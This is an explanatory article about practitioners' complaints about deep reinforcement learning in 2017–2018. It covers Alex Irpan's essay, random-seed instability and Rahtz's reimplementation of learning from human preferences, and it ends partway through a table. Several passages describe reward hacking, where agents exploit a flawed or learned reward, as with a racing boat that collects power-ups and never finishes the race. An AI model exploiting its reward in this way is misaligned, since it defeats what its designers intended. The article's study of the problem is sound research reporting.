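# Practitioner complaints about deep reinforcement learning, 2017–2018: reward design, random seeds and local optima

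## How deep reinforcement learning was trained and tested in 2017

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without correct answers to copy. It receives a number after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. In deep reinforcement learning, the actions are chosen by a neural network, an adjustable function with thousands or millions of weights. The field grew quickly after Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained networks to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013). In 2017 and 2018, people who used these methods every day began to publish accounts of how often the methods failed, including Alex Irpan's essay of February 2018.

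In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) of DeepMind reported that the company's deep Q-network (DQN) beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games, using the same network design and settings for every game. They called it a "general purpose learning agent". A year later DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned partly by reinforcement, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, encouraging hopes that the same approach would lead towards general AI.

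### The loop

The learner is called the agent, and whatever it interacts with is called its environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot and the floor under it. At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. One pass from start to finish, such as a game of Breakout, is an episode. In the Atari experiments, the observation is the last four screen frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The action is one of 4 to 18 joystick moves, and the reward is the change in the score.

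The designer of the task writes the reward function, the rule that turns each step into a number. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. Even without the discount, it is hard to tell which moves earned a reward, because the score for a good move may arrive thousands of steps later, as Mnih and colleagues point out.

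### Learning values: DQN and DDPG

One family of algorithms learns to predict returns. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. An agent with an accurate $Q$ needs no other policy, since it can pick the action with the highest value. DQN trains a network to produce these numbers. After each move from $s$ to a new state $s'$ with reward $r$, it adjusts the network to bring $Q(s,a)$ closer to a target:

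$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The training target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next move. A slightly older copy of the network supplies that value, so the network learns partly from its own estimates. The targets therefore change during training, unlike the fixed labels used in supervised learning.

An agent that always took the highest-valued action would never find out about the others, so DQN explores by taking a random action with a probability that falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

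DQN has one output per possible action, which suits a joystick with a few positions. A motor in a robot's knee can apply any force within a range, so it has infinitely many possible actions. *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that people turned to methods such as DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) for those problems. DDPG trains two networks. The critic estimates $Q$, using the target $r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$, where $\pi(s')$ is the action that the policy would choose next. The policy network, or actor, is updated to produce actions with higher estimated $Q$. DDPG adds random noise to the actor's choices for exploration. It uses data efficiently but is easily destabilized, because errors in the critic mislead the actor. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that DDPG learned some tasks much faster than other methods,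 but that a policy could get much worse in the middle of training.

### Adjusting the policy directly: TRPO and PPO

Policy-gradient methods skip the step of choosing by value. The policy outputs probabilities over actions, the agent samples from them, and the algorithm makes the actions that worked out well more probable. The usual estimate of the direction in which to move the weights $\theta$ is

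$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $N$ is the number of collected steps and $A_t$, the advantage, estimates how much better action $a_t$ was than the policy's average from that state. A positive advantage raises the probability of the action and a negative one lowers it.

This formula gives the direction of an update but not a safe step size. Its estimate is reliable only near the current policy, so a large step can produce a much worse one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that the expected return never falls if each update maximises the estimated improvement minus a large enough penalty for changing the policy. The penalty prescribed by the theory leads to tiny steps, so their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead caps the average change per update. TRPO therefore only approximates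 the algorithm that the proof covers.

Two years later Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the cap with something simpler. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)$$

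With $\epsilon = 0.2$, PPO's objective stops rising once an update has made a good action 20% more likely. On a scale where an untrained random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO with this setting averaged 0.82 over seven simulated robot tasks. The same algorithm without any limit averaged −0.39 because it did extremely badly on one of the seven. The approach is still in use. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the TRPO bound in work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check.

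### Why early luck matters

PPO and TRPO are on-policy methods. They collect a batch of experience with the current policy, use it to update the policy, then discard it and collect another. DQN and DDPG are off-policy methods. They keep past experience in a replay memory, which held the last million frames in the 2013 Atari work, and learn from random samples of it, including moves the current policy would no longer make.

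In both cases the agent produces its own training data, so a bad start changes what it sees next, whereas a supervised learner sees the same labelled pictures however badly it starts. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a network that currently favours moving left, whose next samples come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. They warn that such feedback can trap the learner in a poor solution or make training diverge. Replay memory reduces this effect by averaging over many past policies, but it can hold only what earlier versions of the agent did.

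Duan and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method. The walker tended to learn to throw itself forward and fall over, which briefly earned a high reward, and it never acquired a stable gait. REPS, another algorithm they compared, did badly on average but matched the others from certain starting policies.

The starting policy depends on chance. A run is one complete training of an agent from scratch with one random seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the exploration noise. Two agents trained with different seeds but otherwise identical setups will press different buttons in the first minute, and from then on they learn from different data. The seed also matters in supervised learning, but it cannot change which examples are in the dataset.

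### The standard tests

Researchers used the Atari games to test whether one method could learn many tasks. They trained a new network for every game, however, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026) a network trained on one game could not play another well. Some games remained difficult for years. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that pressing buttons at random almost never earns any. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), Hosu and Rebedea therefore started the agent from positions that human players had reached.

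Researchers studied continuous movement in MuJoCo, a physics simulator they used mostly through OpenAI Gym, a library of ready-made tasks. The simulated bodies are stick figures, usually confined to a plane, and the aim is to move forward quickly. Duan and colleagues published the exact rewards for their versions of the tasks, and Gym's rewards follow the same pattern but differ in detail. In the table, $v$ is forward speed and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ measures how hard the motors work.

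| Task | Body | Reward per step | Does the episode end early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 3 links, 2 motors, in a fluid | $v - 0.005\lVert a\rVert^2$ | No |
| Hopper | one leg, 3 motors | $v - 0.005\lVert a\rVert^2 + 1$ | Yes, if it falls |
| Walker | two legs, 6 motors | $v - 0.005\lVert a\rVert^2$ | Yes, if it falls |
| Half-Cheetah | two legs, 6 motors | $v - 0.05\lVert a\rVert^2$ | No |

The extra 1 for the Hopper is a bonus for staying upright. The Half-Cheetah formula has no term for posture at all.

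These are shaped rewards, which give credit for partial progress, so a body that shuffles forward a few centimetres gets some reward. The agent gets a sparse reward only when it reaches the goal. Duan and colleagues included one such task, in which the swimmer had to find its way through a maze and received 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. All eight algorithms scored zero after 500 training rounds of 50,000 simulated steps each. They never reached the exit, so they had no successes to learn from.

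Researchers reported results as learning curves, which plot average return per episode against training steps and were usually averaged over several runs. The PPO experiments, typical for 2017, trained for one million steps on each of seven MuJoCo tasks, with three seeds per task, and scored each run on its last 100 episodes. Before such a comparison, researchers had to choose the hyperparameters, the settings fixed in advance, such as the learning rate, the size of the network or PPO's $\epsilon$. They also used their own judgment to decide how many seeds were enough. *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* (Achiam, 2018), a guide for newcomers, recommended at least three and preferably ten or more.

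Learning curves are noisy because a small change in the weights can send the agent into quite different situations. The ranking of algorithms can also depend on which part of the curve researchers score. On 49 Atari games, PPO won 30 by average reward over all of training, but ACER won 28 by reward over the last 100 episodes.

A learning curve also doesn't show how the agent behaves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes swimmers that curl up and flail, which earns a return of around 130. The curve rises and levels off just as it would for an agent that had learned to swim, so one has to watch the video to notice the difference.

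### Bad reward or failed search?

If the video shows the wrong behaviour, either the reward function rewards the wrong behaviour, or it rewards the right one and training did not find it. These problems require opposite repairs. A designer can tell them apart by scoring the intended behaviour and the learned behaviour under the same reward function.

If the learned behaviour earns more reward than the intended behaviour, the problem is the reward function. The agent has done what it was trained to do, and a better algorithm would only do it more thoroughly. This is called reward exploitation or reward hacking. If the intended behaviour would earn more, the search has failed, usually because it got stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a quite different one would earn more.

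Mountain Car, one of the small tasks in the Duan benchmark, shows how an agent can fail at search. A car too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to gather speed. The reward at each step is −1 plus the car's height, and the episode ends when the car reaches a height of 0.6 or after 500 steps. An agent could instead drive as far up the slope as the engine allows and stay there. A parked car is always below 0.6, so it loses more than 0.4 per step, or over 200 in a full episode. TRPO's average return over all of training was −61.7. Escaping the valley earns far more reward than parking, so an agent that parks has failed to find the better strategy.

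In the Hopper task, a policy that stays upright without going anywhere for all 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 from the bonus for staying upright. Henderson and colleagues observed DDPG converging on this behavior, while TRPO averaged 2,965.

Because scores differ so much between games, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 during training in the first Atari experiments. They noted that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. In a game with common targets worth 10 points and a rare one worth 500, an agent that hit ten common targets would earn a training reward of 10 and a game score of 100. An agent that spent the same time on the rare target would earn a training reward of 1 and a game score of 500. If the designer wanted high scores, the training reward would favour the wrong behaviour, and more exploration would not help.

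Policies have to be compared by the discounted return that training maximised. Duan and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ but reported undiscounted totals, and in Mountain Car the difference could matter. With the discount, a car parked just under the goal would lose about 40 in all, while one that got out after 80 steps, losing 0.8 at each, would lose about 44. Parking could therefore score better, depending on how high the engine can hold the car, and what looked like a failed search would then be a flaw in the objective.

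Someone also has to supply an example of the intended behaviour, from a hand-written controller, a human player or another algorithm's policy, and for a hard task there may be no example to score. A search can fail for reasons other than a local optimum, such as too short a run or a bug in the program. Achiam warns that broken reinforcement-learning code nearly always fails silently, meaning that it runs without errors but the agent never learns the task.

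## Irpan's essay of February 2018 and its forecasts

Alex Irpan was working on robot learning at Google Brain when he wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), a widely read essay on the failures of his own field. He starts with the failures, then looks at what the successes have in common, and ends with ways the method might become reliable. In the biography on his website, Irpan (2025) writes that as an undergraduate at Berkeley he worked most closely with John Schulman, the first author of the papers that introduced the TRPO and PPO algorithms.

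Irpan had seen newcomers try deep reinforcement learning after an impressive result, and he wrote that they underestimated its difficulty every time. He attributed this to researchers mostly publishing positive results, which make easier stories, even though they get negative results far more often. As a result, people kept rediscovering the same problems on their own. He thought the problems would be easier to solve once people agreed on what they were. He also wanted more people in the field, provided they knew what they were getting into.

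Irpan limited his criticism to the empirical behaviour of agents that use deep neural networks, because the excitement was about using them in large, complicated environments. He was not confident that his criticisms applied to small problems, where a table or a linear formula can replace the network. He believed that deep reinforcement learning could work, and said that he would not be working on it otherwise.

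The essay's best-known number comes from a remark Irpan had made on Facebook. When people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it could not, and he thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time. The figure is a guess about the problems people brought to him, not a count. A summary on the site Curated SQL changes the claim to deep reinforcement learning failing about 70% of the time. Irpan ends the essay by saying that he will keep answering no, but will tell people to ask again in a few years.

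### The failures, in his order

Irpan begins with sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. His main example is Rainbow, a 2017 version of DQN that combined several improvements. Its performance was measured by its median score over 57 Atari games, with each game's score scaled so that human performance was 100%. Rainbow's median passed 100% after about 18 million frames, which is about 83 hours of play per game at Atari's 60 frames per second. The previous record holder had needed 70 million frames, and the original DQN had not reached 100% after 200 million, or 39 days of play.

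Irpan compares the 83 hours with the few minutes most people need to pick up an Atari game. The comparison is a little loose, since picking up a game is not the same as matching the human baseline, but no plausible correction closes the gap. The MuJoCo tasks still took between 100,000 and 10 million steps, even though the agent receives the positions and speeds of the joints directly and doesn't have to interpret images. DeepMind's parkour agents, simulated bodies that learned to run across obstacle courses, needed 64 workers for more than 100 hours. Irpan assumes that each worker was one processor and gives the total as 6,400 CPU hours.

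Irpan agrees that sample efficiency doesn't matter when experience is easy to generate, as it is in games. Experience is harder to generate in most real settings, since a physical robot, for example, cannot practise faster than real time.

His next complaint is that other methods often give better results. In 2012 Tassa and colleagues used model predictive control to move simulated bodies in MuJoCo. Their program used the physics simulator to find the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, started to carry it out, and replanned as the body moved. It ran in nearly real time on 2012 hardware with no training beforehand, and Irpan thought its movements compared well with those of the parkour agents. On Atari, an off-the-shelf tree search that tried out sequences of moves in the game emulator easily outscored DQN.

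Irpan called the Atari comparison unfair, because the planner could consult a perfect copy of the game before each move and DQN did no search at all. The parkour agents were at the same disadvantage against Tassa's program. But someone who only wants the task done may not care about fairness. If an exact simulator is available when the agent has to act, planning with it is often the better choice. A learned policy makes most sense when there is no such simulator or no time to run it. Irpan's rule of thumb was that methods built for a particular problem nearly always work faster and better than reinforcement learning, which is more general and so has to learn from samples what an engineer could have written in. He liked AlphaGo partly because it was a clear exception.

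Irpan then describes reward functions that went wrong, as with a racing boat that collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. He says that even with a good reward, agents often get stuck in poor local optima, like a simulated cheetah that learned to move on its back.

The next complaint is overfitting, when an agent learns the quirks of its training environment and fails outside it. Irpan and his co-authors saw this in their own experiment with a two-player mathematical game whose perfect strategy is known. They trained player 2 against a player 1 that used that strategy, and player 2 became very good. It did worse when they replaced player 1 with a weaker opponent that made mistakes.

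Lanctot and colleagues (2017) found something similar in laser tag. They trained two agents against each other until both had learned to approach and shoot, and did this five times, changing only the random seed. When they matched player 1 from one run with player 2 from another, the agents no longer behaved as they had with their own partners, because each had adapted to one particular opponent.

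This is hard to reconcile with AlphaGo, which also learned by playing against itself but did beat opponents it had not trained against. Irpan guessed that agents learning at the same pace keep challenging each other, whereas an agent that gets ahead learns only to exploit the weaker one. He agreed that training on a wide range of environments should in principle cure overfitting, but he didn't think the methods of 2018 could yet cope with a varied set of tasks. He was waiting for an equivalent of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used to train networks that people then reuse for many vision problems.

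Irpan's last complaint is instability. Three of his ten runs on a small pendulum task failed, although the runs differed only in their random seed. He also quotes a comment by Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, that reinforcement learning "must be forced to work".

### When it does work

Irpan looked for products that used deep reinforcement learning and found very few. His two best examples were both Google projects, one to reduce power use in data centres and one to design neural networks automatically. He suspected that finance companies were experimenting in private. He thought it more likely that the method was not robust enough for wide use than that people had got it to work and were keeping quiet.

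Deep reinforcement learning has found more uses since then. *In Defense of Atari*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop talk, lists successes including the control of hot plasma in fusion reactors, chip layout and the steering of stratospheric balloons. It adds that all of them drew on years of research and expertise, so the field still lacks the plug-and-play technology that Irpan found missing.

From the successes of his own time he drew several conditions that make learning easier. He called none of them strictly necessary.

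The first is almost unlimited experience, which Atari, Go and the parkour simulator all provide. The data centre project probably had it too, because earlier work had shown that neural networks could predict a centre's energy efficiency, and a good predictor can serve as a simulator.

It also helps to simplify the problem. In 2017 OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat professionals in one-on-one matches, but only in the early part of the game, with both sides playing the same character and the program's item purchases coded by hand. A program for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee reached superhuman level with one character on one stage. Irpan did not criticize either project for this, since he saw little sense in attempting the hard version before anyone had solved the easy one.

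The most stable results Irpan knew of came from self-play, in which the agent controls both sides of a competitive game. In a later post revising his forecasts about AI, Irpan (2024) narrowed this claim. He wrote that self-play worked in game-like settings with at most a few hundred entities, a true reward that was neither too easy nor too hard, and an environment that was easy to reset and ran faster than real time. Elsewhere, he wrote, it used compute without producing useful results.

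The remaining conditions concern the reward. Ideally the agent can learn from it and cannot game it, like +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Any shaping creates a risk that the agent will optimise the wrong thing. If the designer has to shape the reward, it should at least be rich, with feedback that comes often and soon after the action responsible. The Smash Bros. program received a reward whenever it dealt or took damage, so every successful attack gave it feedback.

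Irpan applies these conditions to neural architecture search, the research behind Google's automatic network design. An agent proposes a design for an image-recognition network, a computer trains that network fully, and the agent's reward is the network's accuracy on images held back from training. After 12,800 proposals, the agent had found a design as good as the best then known.

Neural architecture search fails the first condition, plentiful experience, because each attempt requires a whole training run. The reward made up for this, because the agent can learn from an improvement as small as 70% to 71% accuracy and does not have to stumble on a rare success. Accuracy is also what the designers wanted to improve. Irpan adds a third reason, that each design choice probably affects accuracy more or less independently of the others, which would make it easier to work out which choice deserved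 the credit. He inferred this by analogy from a study of hyperparameters. Robot tasks are usually the reverse, with simulated attempts that are easy to generate and a reward that only roughly matches the goal.

### How people read it

Irpan logged his working hours, and in *Three Years Later* (2018) he reports spending 53 hours and 20 minutes on the essay's 9,426 words, most of which he wrote between October and Christmas 2017. By August 2018 the page had 145,502 views, while his next most popular post of that year had 3,311. Naik, who wrote a summary a couple of weeks after publication, mentions that the essay was circulating on Twitter.

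Some readers took Irpan's essay as a reason to stay away from deep reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning does not work yet*, a thread on the fast.ai deep learning course forum, one poster describes collecting books on the subject until early 2018, then dropping it within half an hour of reading a tweet by Karpathy and an article that appears to be Irpan's. Irpan had hoped for the opposite. In June 2018 he added a note at the top of the essay asking anyone citing one of his examples to cite the original paper instead.

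Irpan's later remarks about the essay are mostly wry, but he has not retracted its criticisms. In *Thoughts on ICLR 2019*, he reports that strangers at that machine learning conference knew him from his blog, and that a famous post helps with name recognition and not much else. In his 2024 post, he recalls people calling deep reinforcement learning horribly inefficient at the height of the excitement, and agrees that it was. His usual reply had been that learning from scratch was "insane" but a useful way to compare algorithms, and that in the long run people would apply reinforcement learning to models already trained by other means.

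Tessler's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, written at the Technion in Israel, argued that by 2020 new algorithms had dealt with most of the complaints. It cited sample-efficient methods, learning from recorded data or people's preferences, and agents that coped with situations they had not met in training. These examples show that each problem had at least one promising answer, but they do not settle Irpan's complaint, which was about what happens when someone applies an existing algorithm to a new problem. An undated Technion essay on the same website, *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, sides with the pessimists, who held that deep reinforcement learning basically works only with huge amounts of data and on problems where overfitting to the test does no harm.

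### The forecasts

Irpan ended with a list of futures he found plausible, without ranking them or giving dates.

Irpan doubted that faster computers would fix everything, though he expected them to make sample inefficiency matter less. He changed his mind somewhat within four months. In June 2018 OpenAI announced that its team of five Dota 2 agents had beaten an amateur team. OpenAI had trained them with plain PPO on 256 graphics processors, using more than a million observations in each update. Irpan had expected such long games to need something more than PPO. He moved from an even split between hardware and software as the source of AI progress to 60–40 in favour of hardware, and by January 2024 he had reached 80–20. These are impressions about AI as a whole, but the Dota result bears directly on reinforcement learning. In 2019 the same project beat OG, the reigning world champions, by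 two games to none, though with a pool of only 17 characters. Reinforcement learning still needs experience, and more computing power helps by generating far more of it, but only for tasks where a computer can generate that experience.

A world model predicts what will happen after each action. An agent that has learned one can practise on predicted sequences and needs fewer real steps. In 2018 Irpan wrote of this approach, "Everyone wants to do it, not many people know how". He thought models sometimes worked when the state was a short list of numbers, and that predicting images was usually too hard.

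Images are no longer the obstacle. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learns its model from pixels and trains its policy on imagined sequences. It handled more than 150 tasks with a single set of hyperparameters. Sample efficiency on Atari has also improved. A common test, Atari 100k, allows the agent 100,000 decisions per game, or 400,000 frames, which is just under two hours of play. EfficientZero, a 2021 agent that plans with a learned model, passed the human median within that limit, while Rainbow had needed 45 times as many frames.

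The two medians are not quite comparable, because Atari 100k covers 26 games and Rainbow's figure covers 57. According to *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, from 2025, agents can exploit the Atari 100k games because the same actions always produce the same outcome. Researchers can prevent this with "sticky actions", which make the game occasionally repeat the previous move whatever the agent chooses. The gain is real, but its size in less predictable environments is uncertain. Irpan's complaint about Atari's 83 hours is the most outdated of those in his essay.

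Irpan suggested wider use of reinforcement learning as a fine-tuning step, so that the agent starts from a reasonable policy instead of a random one. The first AlphaGo had learned this way, from human games first and then by reinforcement. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, the same way in 2019, with about three days of imitating human games and then 14 days of reinforcement learning. Irpan wrote afterwards that the imitation stage had done better than he expected.

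Companies now routinely train a language model to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described training on answers that a program can check as the new major stage of 2025. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, reports that, according to OpenAI staff, the company's o3 model took ten times the training compute of its predecessor o1. This setting meets several of Irpan's conditions, since practice is easy to generate and the reward is fairly clean. Irpan had written in 2024, "I got my wish, except I'm not happy about it", because researchers who trained models on human preferences told him that almost any reinforcement learning algorithm would do.

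When people can't write a good reward function, a network may be able to learn one from their judgments. Irpan cited a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues in which a reward learned from human ratings was easier to learn from than the original hand-written one. Chatbot developers adopted the idea on a large scale, since nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. But a learned reward is still only an estimate of what people want, and an agent can exploit its errors. In *late o1 thoughts* (2024), Irpan still called reinforcement learning and search "uniquely awful at learning the wrong goal", and credited the success of preference training largely to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

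Many robotics researchers avoided the reward problem by using imitation learning, in which a robot copies demonstrated actions and needs no reward. Irpan (2024), in *switching to ai safety*, written after eight years on Google's robotics team, says that imitation learning had largely replaced reinforcement learning there because it was easier to debug and gave encouraging results sooner. Irpan preferred reinforcement learning because a robot trained by imitation will struggle to do better than its teachers, but he judged that exceeding human ability was not what limited robots.

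The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* compares most reinforcement learning agents to someone who learns a new board game without asking its aim or drawing on other games, and who loses for weeks. Irpan thought the remedy, carrying knowledge over from earlier tasks, was "absolutely the future". He was most excited by meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. For instance, a warehouse robot might learn navigation in general and then adjust to one building.

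Irpan was right that prior knowledge would be valuable but mostly wrong about its source. By 2024 he observed that techniques designed specifically for transfer had fallen out of use, and that huge models trained on internet data handled many new tasks without extra training. Agents that learn from scratch have improved much less at handling new tasks; the single-game Atari networks in *Learning to Play* are an example.

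His last scenario needed no progress in research. A finance company trains a trading agent with three seeds and tries all three on the live market. One loses 2% of revenue, one changes nothing and one gains 2%, so the company uses the third and doesn't care that the result is hard to reproduce. This works because a trained policy can be kept and copied, even if it came from a lucky run. It also assumes that the live test is long enough to distinguish a better policy from luck, and that the bad policies won't do too much damage during the test, which may not hold when the agent controls a machine that can break.

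## Two reimplementations that overran: six weeks and eight months

A researcher who rewrites a published algorithm from its description needs to know whether the new code is right, and a single run, good or bad, can't settle that. The researcher therefore can't keep one lucky run and ignore the others, as the finance company in Irpan's last scenario can. Irpan and Matthew Rahtz, who did his as a side project, both wrote in 2018 about reimplementations that took at least twice as long as they had planned.

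### Irpan's pendulum

Irpan had just started at Google Brain when he set out to implement Normalized Advantage Functions (NAF), a form of Q-learning for continuous actions, which DQN can't handle. For each state, the NAF network outputs one best action, and the estimated value is a parabola that peaks at that action, so the agent doesn't have to search for the maximum.

He allowed two to three weeks to reproduce the results of the NAF paper. He had some experience of deep reinforcement learning and knew a similar programming library, and the paper's first author was an intern at Google Brain who could answer his questions. The work took six weeks because of several software bugs.

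To explain why the bugs were so hard to find, Irpan describes Pendulum, which he calls the simplest continuous control task in OpenAI Gym. The agent observes three numbers and chooses one, the torque on a hinged rod it should balance upright. The reward rises steadily as the rod gets closer to vertical, so the agent gets useful feedback at every step. Three of Irpan's ten runs still failed after he had removed all the bugs, and he wrote that "a 30% failure rate counts as working."

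Ten runs are a small sample, and three failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But Andrej Karpathy gave the same figure in the Hacker News comment that Irpan quotes. Consoling someone whose agent wouldn't learn, Karpathy wrote that reinforcement learning must "be forced to work" and that even a well-tuned algorithm gives a bad policy 30% of the time. He had recently spent about six weeks getting his own policy-gradient program to work half the time on a set of problems, with a GPU cluster and experienced friends to help. In supervised learning, he added, a programmer who makes a mistake usually still gets something better than random.

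Irpan saw a similar failure rate in published work. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching states that change the agent's model of its environment. One test used a version of HalfCheetah that gives a reward of +1 only when the body has moved more than five units forward. The plot shows the median return over ten seeds, with a shaded band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The lower edge of the band is very close to zero, which Irpan took to mean that about a quarter of the runs fail because of the seed alone.

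He still thought the plot was a good argument for VIME, since agents without the bonus almost never reached the goal. These failures are easier to explain than those on the pendulum because the reward is sparse, as it was in the swimmer's maze. Three of the pendulum agents failed even though they had feedback from the first step.

### Rahtz's eight months

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes Rahtz's attempt to reproduce a method for training agents without a hand-written reward function. The method came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent and chose which they preferred. A second network, the reward predictor, learned from these choices to assign a reward to every step. The agent trained on the predicted rewards while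 people kept comparing clips and the predictor kept learning. For most of the tasks tested, five hours of human judgments or less was enough.

The reward predictor learns by trying to guess which clip the person chose. If $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^2)}$$

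where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. If the predictor adds 100 to the reward of every step, both sums grow by the same amount and the probability doesn't change. The human choices therefore can't fix the overall level of the rewards. A predictor can guess every choice correctly and still send the agent rewards of 100.1 and 100.2, which are very hard to learn from. Christiano and colleagues mention their remedy in one sentence: they shifted and scaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread.

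Rahtz's first complete version didn't learn, and he took a couple of months to discover mistakes in this normalisation and in that of the pixels. The video frames went to two training loops, one for the policy and one for the reward predictor, and he had forgotten to normalise them for the predictor. The predictor's accuracy was the obvious thing to check, and it looked fine. He took a long time to think of examining the predicted rewards themselves.

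Rahtz found the cause almost by accident. He had tried giving the network the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves, and it worked much better. This was a known trick, which Karpathy had recommended at a summer school the year before, but Rahtz couldn't see why it should matter so much in such a simple environment. Then he realised that subtracting one frame from the next sets the unchanging background to zero, which suggested that the original pixel values were on the wrong scale.

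His second, stranger example involves dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The reward predictor handles its two clips with two copies of the same network, so dropout should switch off the same parts in both. While tidying up the code, Rahtz noticed that his version switched off different parts in each. After he corrected this, training stopped working altogether, although the predictor was exactly as accurate as before. He offers no explanation. Judging the code only by whether the agent learned would have meant choosing the incorrect version.

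He also took several months to notice a bug in how his program ran tasks in parallel, because its only symptom was a small, unexplained drop in frames processed per second.

Clemens Winter, who spent two years training agents to play a strategy game, had similar trouble. He writes in *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* that he once spent over a month looking for the cause of a severe drop in performance. It was a single input he hadn't normalised, which occasionally took a very large value and destabilised training.

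### What it cost

Rahtz planned for three months, which he considered pessimistic, but needed about eight. Much of the overrun came from other things in his life. His working hours are better evidence about reinforcement learning, since getting the program to work on a supposedly easy environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

He used 442 hours of GPU time, 150 on Google's cloud service and 292 on FloydHub, a cloud service for machine learning. He also lists 7,700 core-hours of CPU time on Google's machines and 1,500 hours on the clock on his university's cluster, where he used 4 to 16 cores at once. His total CPU time was therefore between 13,700 and 31,700 core-hours. He paid about $850 for the two cloud services, a figure that excludes the cluster time.

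Near the end he tried to write a final test for his simplest environment, in which the agent moves a dot to the centre of a square, but he couldn't get the agent to train. He had trusted his settings because he had once seen them work. When he started three copies of that earlier run, only one succeeded.

One success in three is a very rough estimate, since the true rate could be almost anything from 1% to 90%. The earlier success doesn't improve the estimate much, because Rahtz had chosen that run for having worked. He could be sure that he would have to repeat every experiment. Training an agent to play Pong took about ten hours and cost about $5, so trying one idea with three seeds cost about $15.

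He published the finished program as *learning from human preferences*. Training the dot takes about an hour on a machine with a GPU. Pong takes about 13 hours on 16 cores, with the program using the game's real score instead of a person to choose between clips. In the driving game Enduro, the agent learns to stay alongside other cars in about two and a half hours, including an hour for a person to compare 500 pairs of clips. Running all three once, one after another, takes less than 17 hours.

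The program also omits several parts of the original method. Christiano and colleagues used a group of reward predictors and asked people about the clips on which the group disagreed most, but Rahtz picked clips at random, which seemed to work more often. He left out one of their methods of preventing overfitting and their adjustment for human error. He still reached his three goals, although the original paper covered many more tasks. The normalisation, which had taken him months and which the paper covers in one sentence, was essential.

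### Why randomness hides bugs

Irpan wrote that if his supervised learning code did no better than chance 30% of the time, he would be very confident it had a bug. When his reinforcement learning code does no better than chance, the cause could be a bug, bad hyperparameters or bad luck.

Suppose that correct code fails on a fraction $f$ of its runs, and that broken code always fails. The odds of a bug are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't. By Bayes' theorem, each failed run changes them as follows:

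$$\text{odds after a failure} = \frac{1}{f} \times \text{odds before}$$

For Irpan's pendulum, $f$ is 0.3, so one failed run multiplies the odds of a bug by 3.3. Someone who had given a bug a 50% chance should raise that to 77%. At Rahtz's success rate of one in three, a failed run multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the same person should raise the chance to 60%. For comparison, the first row of the table shows correct supervised learning code, which is assumed to fail once in a hundred runs.

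| How often correct code fails | One failure multiplies the odds of a bug by | Chance that correct code fails three times in a row | Failures in a row that correct code would produce less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (assumed, supervised learning) | 100 | 0.0001% | 1 |
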